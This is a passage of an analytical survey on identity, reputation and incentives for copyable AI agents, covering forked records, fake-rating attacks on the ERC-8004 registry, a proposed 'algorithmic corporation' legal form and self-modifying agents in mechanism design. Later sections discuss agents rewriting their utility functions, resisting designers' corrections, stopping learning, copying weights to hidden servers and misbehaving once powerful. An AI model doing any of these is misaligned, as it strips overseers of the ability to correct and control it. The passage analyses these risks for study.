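If every branch inherits the record and is then judged separately, customers get the best prediction at the moment of copying, and marks from before the fork follow every branch. But punishment nearly disappears. Suppose the operator keeps one clean copy in reserve and lets another cheat for a gain of 10. She then deletes the cheat and copies the clean one again, and the new copy inherits a record worth 50. She loses only the cost of making the copy, whereas an ordinary whitewasher would lose the record and return as a newcomer. The record also loses most of its resale value, because a buyer has no reason to pay much for a record that the seller can give to another copy.

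A market could let branches inherit only part of the record. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes giving an agent some standing if trusted agents vouch for it, so an old branch could vouch for a new one. Unless the old branch loses something when the new one cheats, a small family of agents run by an operator could keep vouching for new branches that cheat. Such a penalty would mean that the branches partly share one record.

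When branches share one record completely, bad behavior by any branch hurts them all. This can work well when the branches have a single owner. Firms do something similar when they sell a new product under an established brand. Hakenes and Peitz explain in their review of earlier work that this can reassure customers, because a bad new product would damage the old one's reputation. An operator with ten busy branches has the same reason to check a modified branch before letting it use the shared record. However, the record is less useful for predicting how a particular branch will behave, because it averages over branches that may have become quite different.

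Separate owners have much weaker incentives to prevent cheating. Suppose ten people each own one branch, the record is worth 50 to each of them, and cheating once lowers its value by a tenth. The owner whose branch cheats gains 10 and loses 5, while the other nine lose 45 between them. If one person owned all ten branches, she would lose 50 to gain 10, so she would prevent the cheating.

Bedewi's simulations show how far this kind of free-riding can spread. The agents played the same kind of helping game as in Feldman and Chuang's model. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.7 and raised the recipient's by 1. Unlike in that model, refusing to help harmed an agent's reputation only if the other agent's reputation was at least as good as its own.

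Bedewi then made some of the 100 agents share a single reputation. When 15 agents shared one, cooperation in the whole population fell from over 90% to about 70%. When 30 did, it fell below 1%, although the other 70 still had their own reputations. Agents who never helped anyone could benefit from the reputation earned by the agents they shared it with. Others copied them because they were doing well, and this behavior spread to agents outside the group.

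With the same total number of agents sharing reputations, groups of two kept up more cooperation than groups of five, and both generally did better than one large group. A free-rider among 15 agents can keep benefiting from the reputation the others maintain, but in a pair it soon ruins the reputation it depends on. Even with 30 agents in pairs, though, cooperation fell below 1% if at least 30% of the games were set up between partners. Sharing reputations did less harm when agents dealt mostly with outsiders, whose help still depended on the group's reputation.

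Bedewi's agents each pursued their own success, so these results apply to branches with separate owners and are little evidence about ten copies working for one operator. The results also depend on agents being unable to leave their group. When Bedewi let agents copy successful agents' group memberships as well as their rules, and had them deal only with outsiders where possible, average cooperation was below 10%. An owner who can move her branch from a damaged record to a better one has little reason to protect either record.

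## What should an identity be tied to?

A record follows whatever its name is tied to, which could be one running agent, one version of the software, or the person who profits from it. That choice also determines how hard it is to get a second name. An identity scheme deters extra names when the money and effort needed to get them outweigh the benefit of using them.

To deter people from creating extra names, *k* extra names must cost more than *k* names can gain, for every *k*. Sometimes an organiser can check this one name at a time. If a platform pays $10 to every account, each extra account must cost more than $10. With votes, the organiser has to compare whole batches. Suppose Ada would gain $1,000 from winning a vote, and her side needs 21 more votes. The first 20 extra names are worth nothing to her without the 21st, but all 21 together are worth $1,000, so names must cost more than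 $1,000/21, or about $48 each, to deter her.

The table compares things a name could be tied to. *Attested hardware* contains a chip that uses a key from the manufacturer to sign statements about the machine. A *configuration fingerprint* is a short code computed from an agent's files, so it changes whenever the files do.

| Tied to | Extra names | Copies | Forks | Modification | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
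| A unique person | One each, unless people lend theirs | No limit; all share one name | Share one name | Not visible | Excludes people who can't prove who they are; gives the issuer power |
| A deposit | Expensive only if misuse forfeits it | Limited if each copy needs its own | As for copies | Not visible, but money is at risk | Excludes the poor |
| Computing power | One per machine's worth of work | Each running copy can qualify | As for copies | Not visible | Favours owners of cheap computing |
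| Attested hardware | One per chip | One name per machine | One name per machine | Visible if the chip reports the software | Gives chip makers power; excludes older machines |
| A configuration fingerprint | No limit, since any edit makes a new one | All share one | Separate once the files differ | Visible | Reveals who runs the same software |
| An operator | One per verified operator | All lead to the operator | All lead to the operator | Not visible, but the operator stays answerable | Makes dealings traceable |
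| A legal entity | One per registration | The entity answers for all | The entity answers for all | Not visible, but the entity stays answerable | Fees exclude small users; owners go on record |

### Deposits, puzzles and chips

A refundable deposit costs much less than its face value. If each name in Ada's vote needs a $100 deposit for a month, and she could otherwise earn 6% a year on the money, each name costs her 50 cents and 21 names cost $10.50. The deposits deter her much only if she might lose them. If the organiser cancels her votes and keeps all 21 deposits whenever it catches her, it has to catch her about 32% of the time to deter her. Deposits therefore work better against cheating that a customer will notice and report than against extra votes, which the people they harm may never notice.

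Computing puzzles impose a cost on every voter, including honest ones. Douceur's puzzles limited an attacker to as many names as her machines could support at once, but Ada can rent machines. If each puzzle keeps a $2-an-hour machine busy for an hour, she can rent 21 machines and get 21 names for $42. To raise the price to $48 a name, the organiser would have to make every voter's machine work for a full day.

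Attested chips have the same weakness if the organiser accepts rented machines, since a cloud company has thousands of genuine chips. But a chip can also report which software it has loaded, so a customer can find out about a modification. Many agents, however, run only a small program locally and send their requests to a model on another company's machines. The local chip's report covers only that program, so the customer learns about a change to the model only if the model provider's machines also report what they have loaded.

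### Fingerprints identify software, not participants

Changing one comma in an agent's instructions gives it a new fingerprint, so fingerprints don't limit how many names a participant can use. Every exact copy of an agent also has the same fingerprint, even if the copies work for rival firms. An auctioneer who identified bidders by fingerprint could count two rival firms as one bidder and still let a third bidder enter fifty times.

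Fingerprints are more useful for prediction. A customer who sees that an agent's fingerprint has changed knows that its old record may describe different software. But it is hard to decide which files the fingerprint should cover. If it includes an agent's memory, it changes after every job, and no agent keeps a record for long. If it leaves memory out, two forks that have learned quite different things have the same fingerprint. The customer also needs proof that the agent is running those files, and attested hardware is a good way to provide it.

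Combining several ties avoids some of these problems. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, the address where it offers its service, its model or software version, the payments it may make, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity, because registering a name once does not help if the operator later replaces the code. Such links would let a market keep the separate version and operator records suggested earlier. But they don't make names scarce, because an operator who can pass as two operators can have a complete set of links for each.

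### One credential per person

The most direct way to make names scarce is to give each person one. Adler and colleagues proposed this in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not applied before, and gives her one credential. She can then use a different pseudonym on each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link her activities. This resembles the certified names that Friedman and Resnick suggested, but it also has a newer purpose, to show that an account has a person behind it and not just software.

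An honest participant doesn't have to put down a deposit or solve a puzzle to get a name under this scheme. But an issuer needs something like official documents or body measurements to recognise repeat applicants, so people who lack documents or don't trust the issuer may be left out. Relying on several issuers reduces the power of each, but a person might then get a credential from every one, so a site that accepts five issuers could face five names per person.

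People can also still get a second name by borrowing or buying someone else's credential. Ada needs 21 names, so if people will lend theirs for $5 each, she pays $105 to gain $1,000. People who never meant to take part give up little by lending their credentials, so credentials are likely to be cheapest where few people care about the result, such as a vote on the rules of a small online market. A site can raise the price by asking for a face scan at every use, but users lose some privacy, and Ada can still pay people to sit in front of the camera.

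Even if nobody lends out a credential, it doesn't show how many agents its holder runs. This doesn't matter in a vote with one ballot per person, because a hundred copies under one credential still share one ballot. It does matter when a site collects reports, because one person may file a hundred reports from copies of the same agent. A hundred people with genuine credentials may also file a hundred reports between them, all from copies of the same agent.

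### IDs and registries for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving IDs to the agents themselves. Each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, would have its own ID, with information attached about the system it belongs to. Similarly, each aircraft has its own registration, and investigators who know its type can look up what has happened to others of that type. A customer could tell two copies of an agent apart, still see that they were copies, and know whom to contact if one malfunctioned. The IDs would not be scarce, however, since an operator could get another by starting another instance.

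The largest open experiment with agent names is ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard mentioned earlier, which also runs on similar blockchains. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) describes three public registries: one for identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Each identity is a token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and can sell it or change the file that describes what the agent does. The name is therefore tied to a token rather than to a person, a machine or a piece of software.

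*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found 173,473 registered agents on the three blockchains it covers by 13 May 2026, less than four months after the launch. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. The study found no confirmed deployment of the registry for independent checks, so customers had to rely on ratings.

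The ratings fail the price test by a wide margin. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The registry's software doesn't let an agent's owner rate her own agent, but she can do it from another account, so the rule works only if everyone has one name. Nor does the registry set a scale. Some entries are scores out of 100, and others are dollars of revenue. If a customer takes a plain average of *n* ratings with mean *m*, a single new rating of

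(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its score down to zero.

People were already exploiting this. The study flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated false-name activity. Without their ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no valid rating left. These figures depend on how well the flags separate false names from real customers with similar habits.

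Counting owners is no easier than counting reviewers. The top 1% of accounts on Ethereum held 58.5% of its registered agents, but ownership may be less concentrated than that because some large holders are platforms that register agents for other people. One account on Base received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Those addresses could belong to thousands of users or to far fewer.

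The specification expects customers, or services they trust, to choose which reviewers to count, and doesn't recommend a plain average. The result then depends on the reviewers' own reputations, and the study found that no system for rating reviewers existed yet. *AgentValve* (2026) instead tries to limit how much a buyer's agent can lose by trusting a score. It uses a network in which agents extend limited trust to one another, which caps the gain from invented names much as the maximum-flow scores described earlier do.

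Public registries also reduce privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that ERC-8004 leaves a permanent public record of which agents have dealt with which clients. A competitor could use it to work out a firm's suppliers. ACTA would let agents prove particular facts, such as their audit score or that a person stands behind them, without adding to that record. But if customers can't link an agent's dealings, they find it harder to notice when one person has posed as twenty satisfied clients.

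*AgentValve* still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard in October 2026, although the standard's software had been running since January. Other standards already build on it. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), which has final status, sets out five kinds of check for agents registered under ERC-8004. These cover an agent's token, media content, blockchain code, web application and wallet, but not the model behind the agent.

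Official work began at about the same time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project to demonstrate how to apply existing identity standards to software agents, and took comments until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury describes a project about agents inside businesses, where they are easiest to count, and notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that their proposed controls depend on.

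### Which human, and which agent?

A legal scheme needs a way to identify who should pay when an agent causes harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

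*Thin identity* connects each act to a human who may have to answer for it. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the checks banks run on new customers. They think it is necessary but insufficient, because an owner who chooses and instructs an agent carefully may still be unable to predict or watch everything it does, and punishing the owner then prevents little. They want the law to be able to influence the agent directly, just as it can punish both a shop and its assistant when the assistant attacks a customer.

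*Thick identity* divides the mass of models, copies and sessions into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. To explain why the division has to follow goals, Arbel and colleagues imagine twins called Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both, because otherwise one will take the blame while the other carries on. For the law's purposes, the twins are two agents in the first case and one in the second.

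Applying this to software would require knowing what each agent wants, and nobody can reliably read that from a model's weights. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal form under which agents would sort themselves.

### Algorithmic corporations

An *algorithmic corporation*, or *A-corp*, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. When it is set up, an agent chosen as manager receives a secret digital key that lets it act for the company. The manager can give other agents limited permissions. In the household example, the manager might let one copy inspect the network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. A public registry would record the company's owners and the matching public keys, so a bank could check within milliseconds whether an agent had the authority it claimed.

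The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act, regardless of which copy did it, whether that copy still existed or whether its model had just been changed. Investigators could trace the permission back to the A-corp and then to its owners, which would supply thin identity. This avoids the problem of who inherits a record after a fork, because the record belongs to the company and not to either branch. However, this arrangement doesn't help a customer predict how a new model will perform.

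Arbel and colleagues offer two arguments that A-corps would also produce thick identity. The argument from incentives has these premises:

- Agents need resources to pursue their goals, and computing power to run at all.
- They can hold and use those resources only through an A-corp.
- The law pays for an A-corp's wrongs out of its property, whichever of its agents was responsible.
- A manager that gives broad powers to an agent with different goals can therefore lose the resources it needs, and no court will return them.
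- A manager can judge, at least roughly, which agents share its goals.

Managers would then give broad powers only to agents whose goals match their own, and narrow powers to the rest. The A-corp would behave like a single agent with coherent goals. It would also try to avoid lawsuits, even if none of its agents cared about the law, because paying damages would leave it less money to spend on those goals.

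The premise about judging goals looks the weakest. Arbel and colleagues describe cases where a manager can't safely rely on an exact copy, even though it might reasonably expect the copy to share its goals. Two copies can safely share the company's money if both want users to get help, whoever provides it, but they are rivals if each wants to be the one that helps. They may also be rivals if one has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. A cautious manager could start with small permissions and extend them as it gained confidence, as employers do.

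The argument also holds only if agents will still want the resources later. An agent whose only goal is to finish a job this afternoon loses nothing if its A-corp goes bankrupt tomorrow.

Arbel and colleagues expect managers to make mistakes, and their argument from selection is meant to cover them:

- Some managers will give broad powers to agents with conflicting goals.
- Those agents will each hurry to spend the A-corp's money before the others do.
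- An A-corp that runs out of money can't buy computing power, so it stops operating.
- Better-organised A-corps will survive, and developers and users will learn which models manage them well.

After a while, most of the A-corps still operating should therefore be coherent. This seems plausible for A-corps that have to support themselves, but an owner with enough money can keep funding a badly run one. New A-corps also enter all the time, and these have not yet gone through selection.

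Selection for solvency can also favour bad conduct. Suppose an A-corp makes $100 from each fraud, but gets caught one time in ten and pays $500. It gains an average of $50 per fraud, so a well-organised A-corp that commits fraud will grow. Coherence makes it possible for penalties to work, but somebody still has to detect the offence and set the penalty high enough.

### Shell companies

The largest penalty an A-corp can face depends on what it owns. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owners normally lose only what they have put into the company. Suppose an A-corp's work has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage, and a $20,000 precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents an average loss of $100,000. But an A-corp with $50,000 can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is $5,000, and it will skip the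 precaution. The precaution pays for itself only if the A-corp has at least $200,000.

This gives an owner a reason to use several A-corps, much as a Sybil attacker uses several accounts. If Ada has one A-corp with $500,000, it will take the precaution, but if she moves the risky work and $50,000 of that money to a second A-corp, the second one will not take it.

Arbel and colleagues reply that each A-corp would have registration and capital costs, and that splitting gets in the way of business. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Registration costs would stop Ada from creating a company for every small task, but not from creating one for a task that saves her $20,000. The AT&T comparison is also less convincing for companies run by software, because in Arbel and colleagues' design an A-corp can give permissions to another A-corp as easily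 as to one of its own agents. A group of shells could therefore work together almost like one company.

Their stronger reply is that the owners are on record. Courts can already make owners pay personally when they give a company too little capital, mix its money with their own, or use it to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules strictly to A-corps, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. Unlimited liability would remove Ada's gain from splitting, because she could lose the same $500,000 however many companies she divided it among. It would not help against an owner who has no money or who lives where the court can't reach her. A minimum capital requirement would help in those cases, but like any large deposit it would shut out people with small businesses.

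Owners can also weaken an A-corp without splitting it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may take out all the A-corp's money as dividends if its agents' goals differ from hers. An A-corp that pays out its profits every month never has much to lose, so the threat of damages has little effect on its agents.

They say that they will answer objections about criminals who switch identities and about single catastrophic harms, but their replies don't address either directly. The closest is their answer to the worry that an agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. They argue that an A-corp's assets can be seen and confiscated under the law, that agents with a legal way to gain resources have less reason to break away, and that other A-corps would help defend a system they profit from. These points give an agent reasons to wait, but they don't deter an agent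 that expects one act to make confiscation impossible.

### Agents that stay outside

Arbel and colleagues compare an agent without an A-corp to a person without a bank account. If it copied its weights to a hidden server, it would still need to buy computing power, and sellers would prefer customers whose contracts they could enforce. This should hinder an agent that has to buy what it needs from law-abiding firms, but it makes little difference to one that runs on its owner's machines or on stolen computing power.

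Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies and customers to adopt the scheme voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its credentials. Some agents would present false credentials, some customers would prefer an anonymous seller, and others would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose eventually requiring any agent that takes significant actions in public to register and show its credentials, and requiring businesses to check them. A business that didn't check could be jointly liable for the harm. Regulators could begin with areas such as finance and health care.

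The requirement would apply only to agents, so people could go on shopping and signing up for services as they do now. An agent could therefore avoid the requirement by logging in to its owner's account and passing as her. To prevent this, a business would have to know whether it was dealing with a person. A personhood credential is meant to prove that, but the owner can give hers to the agent along with her password.

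## Do incentives work on an agent that can change its goals and abilities?

A court or market can identify the right agent and still fail to influence it. A fine deters an agent that wants money, but an agent that can edit its own goals might stop wanting money instead of behaving well. Mechanism designers usually avoid this problem by treating a participant's type as fixed. In strategy-proof mechanisms, they can often let the type change without losing much.

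### Changing a preference works like misreporting it

Suppose an agent values a server at $60 and the highest rival bid in a second-price auction is $80. If the agent bids truthfully, it loses the auction and gains nothing. Before the auction, it could instead edit itself to value the server at $120, and then bid truthfully. It would win and pay $80, which is a $40 gain by its new preferences but a $20 loss by its old ones. It would have had the same $20 loss if it had kept its old preferences and bid $120.

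The same reasoning applies to any mechanism in which participants report their types. Write *v* for the agent's original preferences, *w* for the new ones, and *f*(*r*) for the result when it reports *r* and the other reports stay the same. If it adopts *w* and reports truthfully, the result is *f*(*w*), the same as if it had kept *v* and falsely reported *w*. In a strategy-proof mechanism, an agent with preferences *v* never prefers *f*(*w*) to *f*(*v*), so it cannot gain from changing its preferences, as judged by the original ones.

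In other mechanisms, an agent can gain by editing itself even when lying would fail. Suppose a charity gives free computing time to the agent that needs it most, and inspects each agent's configuration to check its claims. The inspection catches an agent that falsely claims an urgent need, but not one that has edited itself to have that need. Inspection is therefore a poor substitute for strategy-proofness when agents can edit themselves.

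The argument also assumes that nobody else behaves differently because of the change. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that only wants units will accept 1, so the proposer offers 1. But if the responder first edits itself to refuse anything less than 8, and the proposer sees this, the proposer does best to offer 8 and keep 2. The responder gets 7 more units than before, which is a gain by its original preferences.

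The responder wouldn't get a better offer just by announcing that it will refuse low ones, because the proposer knows that an unedited responder does better to accept 1 than to refuse it. Editing itself in secret would leave the responder worse off than not editing itself, since the proposer would still offer 1 and the responder would refuse it and get nothing.

Even a second-price auction has this weakness if bidders decide whether to take part. Suppose bidding costs Ben $1, and the agent that values the server at $60 visibly edits itself to value it at $1,000. Ben values the server at $80, but he now expects to lose, so he stays away. If nobody else bids, the agent gets the server for free. The auction is still strategy-proof for everyone who enters, but that doesn't stop an agent from editing itself to deter others from entering.

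### Owners who want aggressive managers

Economists have studied this effect in firms since the 1980s, when John Vickers and others developed the theory of *strategic delegation*. An owner may give her manager goals different from her own because of how rivals will react to those goals. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two firms whose owners care only about profit but can reward their managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue.

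Suppose each unit costs $30 to make, and the market price is $60 minus the total number of units sold. If both managers maximise profit, each firm sells 10 units at $40 and earns $100. Now suppose one owner has her manager maximise a weighted sum of profit (75%) and sales revenue (25%). Her manager acts as if a unit cost only $22.50, and sells 15 units. The rival manager expects this and sells only 7.5. The price falls to $37.50, but the first firm's profit rises to $112.50, while its rival's falls to $56.25.

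The rival's owner has the same reason to reward sales. In equilibrium, both owners give sales a weight of 20%, and each firm sells 12 units at $36 and earns $72. Both owners would earn more if neither could choose her manager's goals, though their customers would pay more. When firms sell differentiated products and compete by setting prices, owners instead reward managers for keeping sales low, because a manager who sets a high price encourages the rival manager to raise hers.

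These results require managers to know one another's incentives. Fershtman and Judd thought this reasonable because firms rarely change such contracts, and because managers would learn about each other through repeated dealings. The first reason is weaker for software. Once the rival has settled on 7.5 units, the first owner could secretly switch back to an agent that maximises profit, which would sell 11.25 units and earn her about $127. A rival who knows she can do this has little reason to cut back.

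### Which preferences spread?

If operators copy the agents that earn most, preferences can also change without anyone choosing them strategically. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied populations in which an agent's preferences determine what it does, but its actual payoff determines how fast its type multiplies. They found that the outcome depends on whether agents can observe each other's preferences.

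Two agents that meet to exchange data can each use an old protocol or a new one. They earn 1 each if both use the old protocol, 2 each if both use the new one, and nothing if they use different ones. Everyone starts with the old protocol. If preferences are hidden, an agent that prefers the new protocol earns almost nothing, because its partners keep using the old one. If preferences are visible, agents that prefer the new protocol can use it with each other and use the old one with everyone else. They earn 1 from meeting the others, as everyone does, and 2 from meeting each other, so they multiply.

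Dekel and colleagues proved that every stable outcome is efficient when agents can observe each other's preferences. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium, and any equilibrium in which a deviating agent would strictly lose is stable. This includes the equilibrium where everybody uses the old protocol.

They also found that an inefficient equilibrium can become unstable even if agents only rarely see each other's preferences clearly. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that an almost uninformative signal doesn't have this effect, however often agents receive it. In the protocol example, most partners who look like newcomers under such a signal are ordinary agents, so a newcomer that acts on the signal usually earns nothing.

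Changing preferences is only one way for an agent to commit itself. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* considers agents that can commit to an action whatever they believe about the other player. When this is possible, maximising a utility function that includes concern for others is no longer the only stable strategy. In the ultimatum game, the responder could keep its old goals and simply add a visible instruction to refuse less than 8. (Agents that can read each other's code can make more complicated commitments.)

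### When does an agent want to rewrite its own goals?

An agent may also want to edit its goals when nobody is watching. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets a reward for winning and discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, the program can replace its *utility function*, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that gives every outcome the highest score.

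Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates plans. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by which utility function they use to judge the future, and by whether they foresee that editing themselves will change how they act.

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have then. It enters the command, because every later position will then score perfectly.
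- An *ignorant* agent uses its current goals but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it edits. It sees no difference between editing and not editing, and might damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current goals and foresees how the edited version would play. It rejects the command because that version would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will edit itself only in ways that keep all its later actions optimal by its original goals. A fine that would deter it before it could edit itself therefore still deters it once it can. But a hedonistic agent that expects a fine could edit itself to be satisfied with paying it.

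The proof assumes that the world responds to an agent's actions but never to its edits to itself. This assumption fails in the ultimatum game, where a realistic responder has a good reason to change its goals. After the change, it would not want to change them back, because it would now prefer to refuse an offer of 1. Its threat to refuse low offers is therefore more credible than that of a manager whose owner can replace her, unless an operator can restore the responder from a backup.

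The same resistance to change is a problem when the original goals are wrong, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they built it to learn its goals gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning.

Real agents also make mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked how much damage small mistakes can do. In their model, an agent can earn up to 1 unit of value per step and gives each step γ times the weight of the one before. If it accepts any choice that is within ε of the best one, self-modification can cost it as much as

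min(ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

of the value still available at step *t*. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most it could earn from any step onwards is 10 units. An edit that destroys 1.9 of those units fifty steps from now counts as a loss of only 0.01 today, so the agent may accept it. By step 67, such edits could have cost it everything.

Errors in what the agent knows are less dangerous. If it optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 units, however long it runs. Such an agent has no reason to make edits that score badly on its own slightly mistaken utility function. Tětek and colleagues calculated worst cases and left out operators who might notice the drift and correct it. Even so, penalties that work on an agent today are not guaranteed to work after it has edited itself many times.

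### Users who mislead their own agents

People who use bidding software can change its goal by entering a different value for the item being sold. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a learning agent what an item is worth to them and let it bid in a long series of auctions. The agents are *regret-minimising*, which means that over time each does almost as well on average as it would have with the best single bid chosen in hindsight. One common method starts with every bid equally likely and gives more weight to bids that would have earned more so far.

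In a simulated second-price auction, one agent valued the item at $1 and the other at 50 cents. The first soon learned to bid above 50 cents every time. From then on, the second agent lost no matter what it bid, so it could not learn which bids were better, and its bids remained spread between zero and 50 cents. The first agent therefore paid an average of about 27 cents, instead of the 50 cents it would have paid if the second had bid its full value.

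Now suppose Ada values the item at 40 cents and Ben values it at 50. If both tell their agents the truth, Ben's agent wins. If Ada tells hers that the item is worth $1, it nearly always wins, even though Ben values the item more. She pays about 27 cents and gains about 13 cents each time.

This doesn't contradict the proof that second-price auctions are strategy-proof, because that proof assumes the other bids are fixed. Ada's false report affects what Ben's agent learns, and therefore how it bids later. As in the ultimatum game, she gains because somebody else responds to her agent's altered preferences.

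First-price auctions gave the opposite result. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if two agents use learning algorithms from a large class and their bidding settles down, the agent with the higher value wins and pays roughly the other's value. The users are then in effect in a second-price auction, so they have no reason to lie to their agents. An auctioneer who expects such agents might therefore prefer a first-price auction, even though it isn't strategy-proof.

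The companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), extends the analysis to other games. A user may gain by misinforming her agent even when one action is best for her whatever the others do. This happens if she would do better by committing to a different action first and letting the others respond. In one example, such lies leave both users better off.

When two firms compete on quantity, however, both end up worse off. With the figures from the managers' example, each firm would tell its agent that a unit costs $24 instead of $30, and would earn $72 instead of $100. Fershtman and Judd's managers also act as if the cost were $24. But the learning agents never see one another's instructions and respond only to how much the other firm sells, so an agent's goals can influence rivals even if nobody can inspect them.

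Users can also pay one another while their agents learn. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) found that in second-price auctions, these payments lead to strong collusion, which may reduce the auctioneer's revenue to zero.

One remedy is to give losing agents feedback they can learn from. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proposes running a second-price auction most of the time and occasionally replacing it with another truthful auction in which a wrong bid is more likely to lower the bidder's payoff. For example, the auctioneer could pick a bidder and a price at random, and sell the item to that bidder at that price if the bid is at least as high. An agent that would always lose the second-price auction then earns more by bidding its true value. These replacement auctions cost the auctioneer revenue, but if they are too rare, the agents take longer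 to learn to bid truthfully.

### Paying for a better agent

Participants can also change their types by improving their abilities. Suppose Ada's agent could earn $6 with an item and Ben's could earn $8. Ada can spend $3 on an upgrade that would let her agent earn $12 with the item. Without the upgrade, Ben wins the second-price auction and Ada gains nothing. With the upgrade, she wins, pays $8 and gains 12 − 8 − 3 = $1. The total value created, minus the cost of the upgrade, also rises by $1, from $8 to $9. If the upgrade cost $5, Ada would lose $1 and the total would fall by $1, so she wouldn't buy it.

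The two gains match because the auction charges Ada the value that Ben loses when she wins. They also match in VCG auctions with many items. Each bidder's gain equals the total value when she takes part minus the value the others could have had without her. Her upgrade doesn't affect the value the others could have had, so it changes her gain and the total by the same amount.

William Rogerson showed in 1992 that every strategy-proof and efficient mechanism has an equilibrium in which participants make the investments that are best for the group. Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015), in *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, proved that strategy-proofness is also necessary for this. If a mechanism is efficient when everyone reports truthfully but isn't strategy-proof, some participant will have a reason to make investments that aren't best for the group.

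To see why, suppose Ada could gain by pretending to value the item more than she does. If she buys an upgrade that makes her really value it that much, she gets the same result as by pretending, plus the extra value she now places on what she wins. That extra value is at least as large as the upgrade's benefit to the group, so her return exceeds the group's by at least the amount she could have gained by lying. If the upgrade costs more than the group's return but less than hers, she will buy it even though it is wasteful.

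For example, suppose the highest bidder pays half her own value, and everyone reports honestly. Ada would then buy the $12 upgrade even for $5, because she would pay only $6 for the item and gain $1. The group would lose $1.

Hatfield and colleagues also showed that a mechanism that is nearly strategy-proof and efficient encourages investment that is correspondingly close to efficient. According to *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, the results hold when participants are uncertain about the future and apply to workers who invest in skills before entering a job market. Auctions that sell every unit at the same price encourage approximately efficient investment, as do auctions with both buyers and sellers.

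### Improvements that harm others

Participants may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose Ben can also upgrade, spending $2 to raise his value from $8 to $13. The best outcome, a total of $11, is for only Ben to upgrade. But if he expects Ada to upgrade, he expects to pay $12 for the item and lose $1 overall, so he doesn't upgrade. If Ada expects him not to upgrade, she does. Each choice is the best response to the other, but the total is only $9.

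The theorems also assume that an investment affects only the investor's own value. Suppose Ada instead spends 50 cents on an agent that wins over some of Ben's customers. Her value for the item stays at $6, while his falls from $8 to $5. She wins, pays $5 and gains 50 cents, but the total falls from $8 to $5.50. Her payment covers the $5 that Ben could still have earned with the item, but not the $3 she cost him by taking his customers.

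Another problem arises in large auctions, where finding the best allocation can take too long and the auctioneer uses a faster algorithm that comes close. Bidders may still have no reason to lie, but their payments no longer match their effects on others. Suppose a server has room for both Ada's task, worth $1, and other people's tasks, worth $10 in total. To save time, the algorithm serves only one bidder if her bid is at least 99% of the total of all bids, so it always achieves at least 99% of the highest possible value.

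Ada can spend $998 to make her task worth $1,000. This raises its value by $999, so she gains $1. But her bid is now more than 99% of the total, and the algorithm drops everyone else. After subtracting the $998, the total falls from $11 to $2, although $12 was possible. With larger figures, the outcome can achieve almost none of the possible total.

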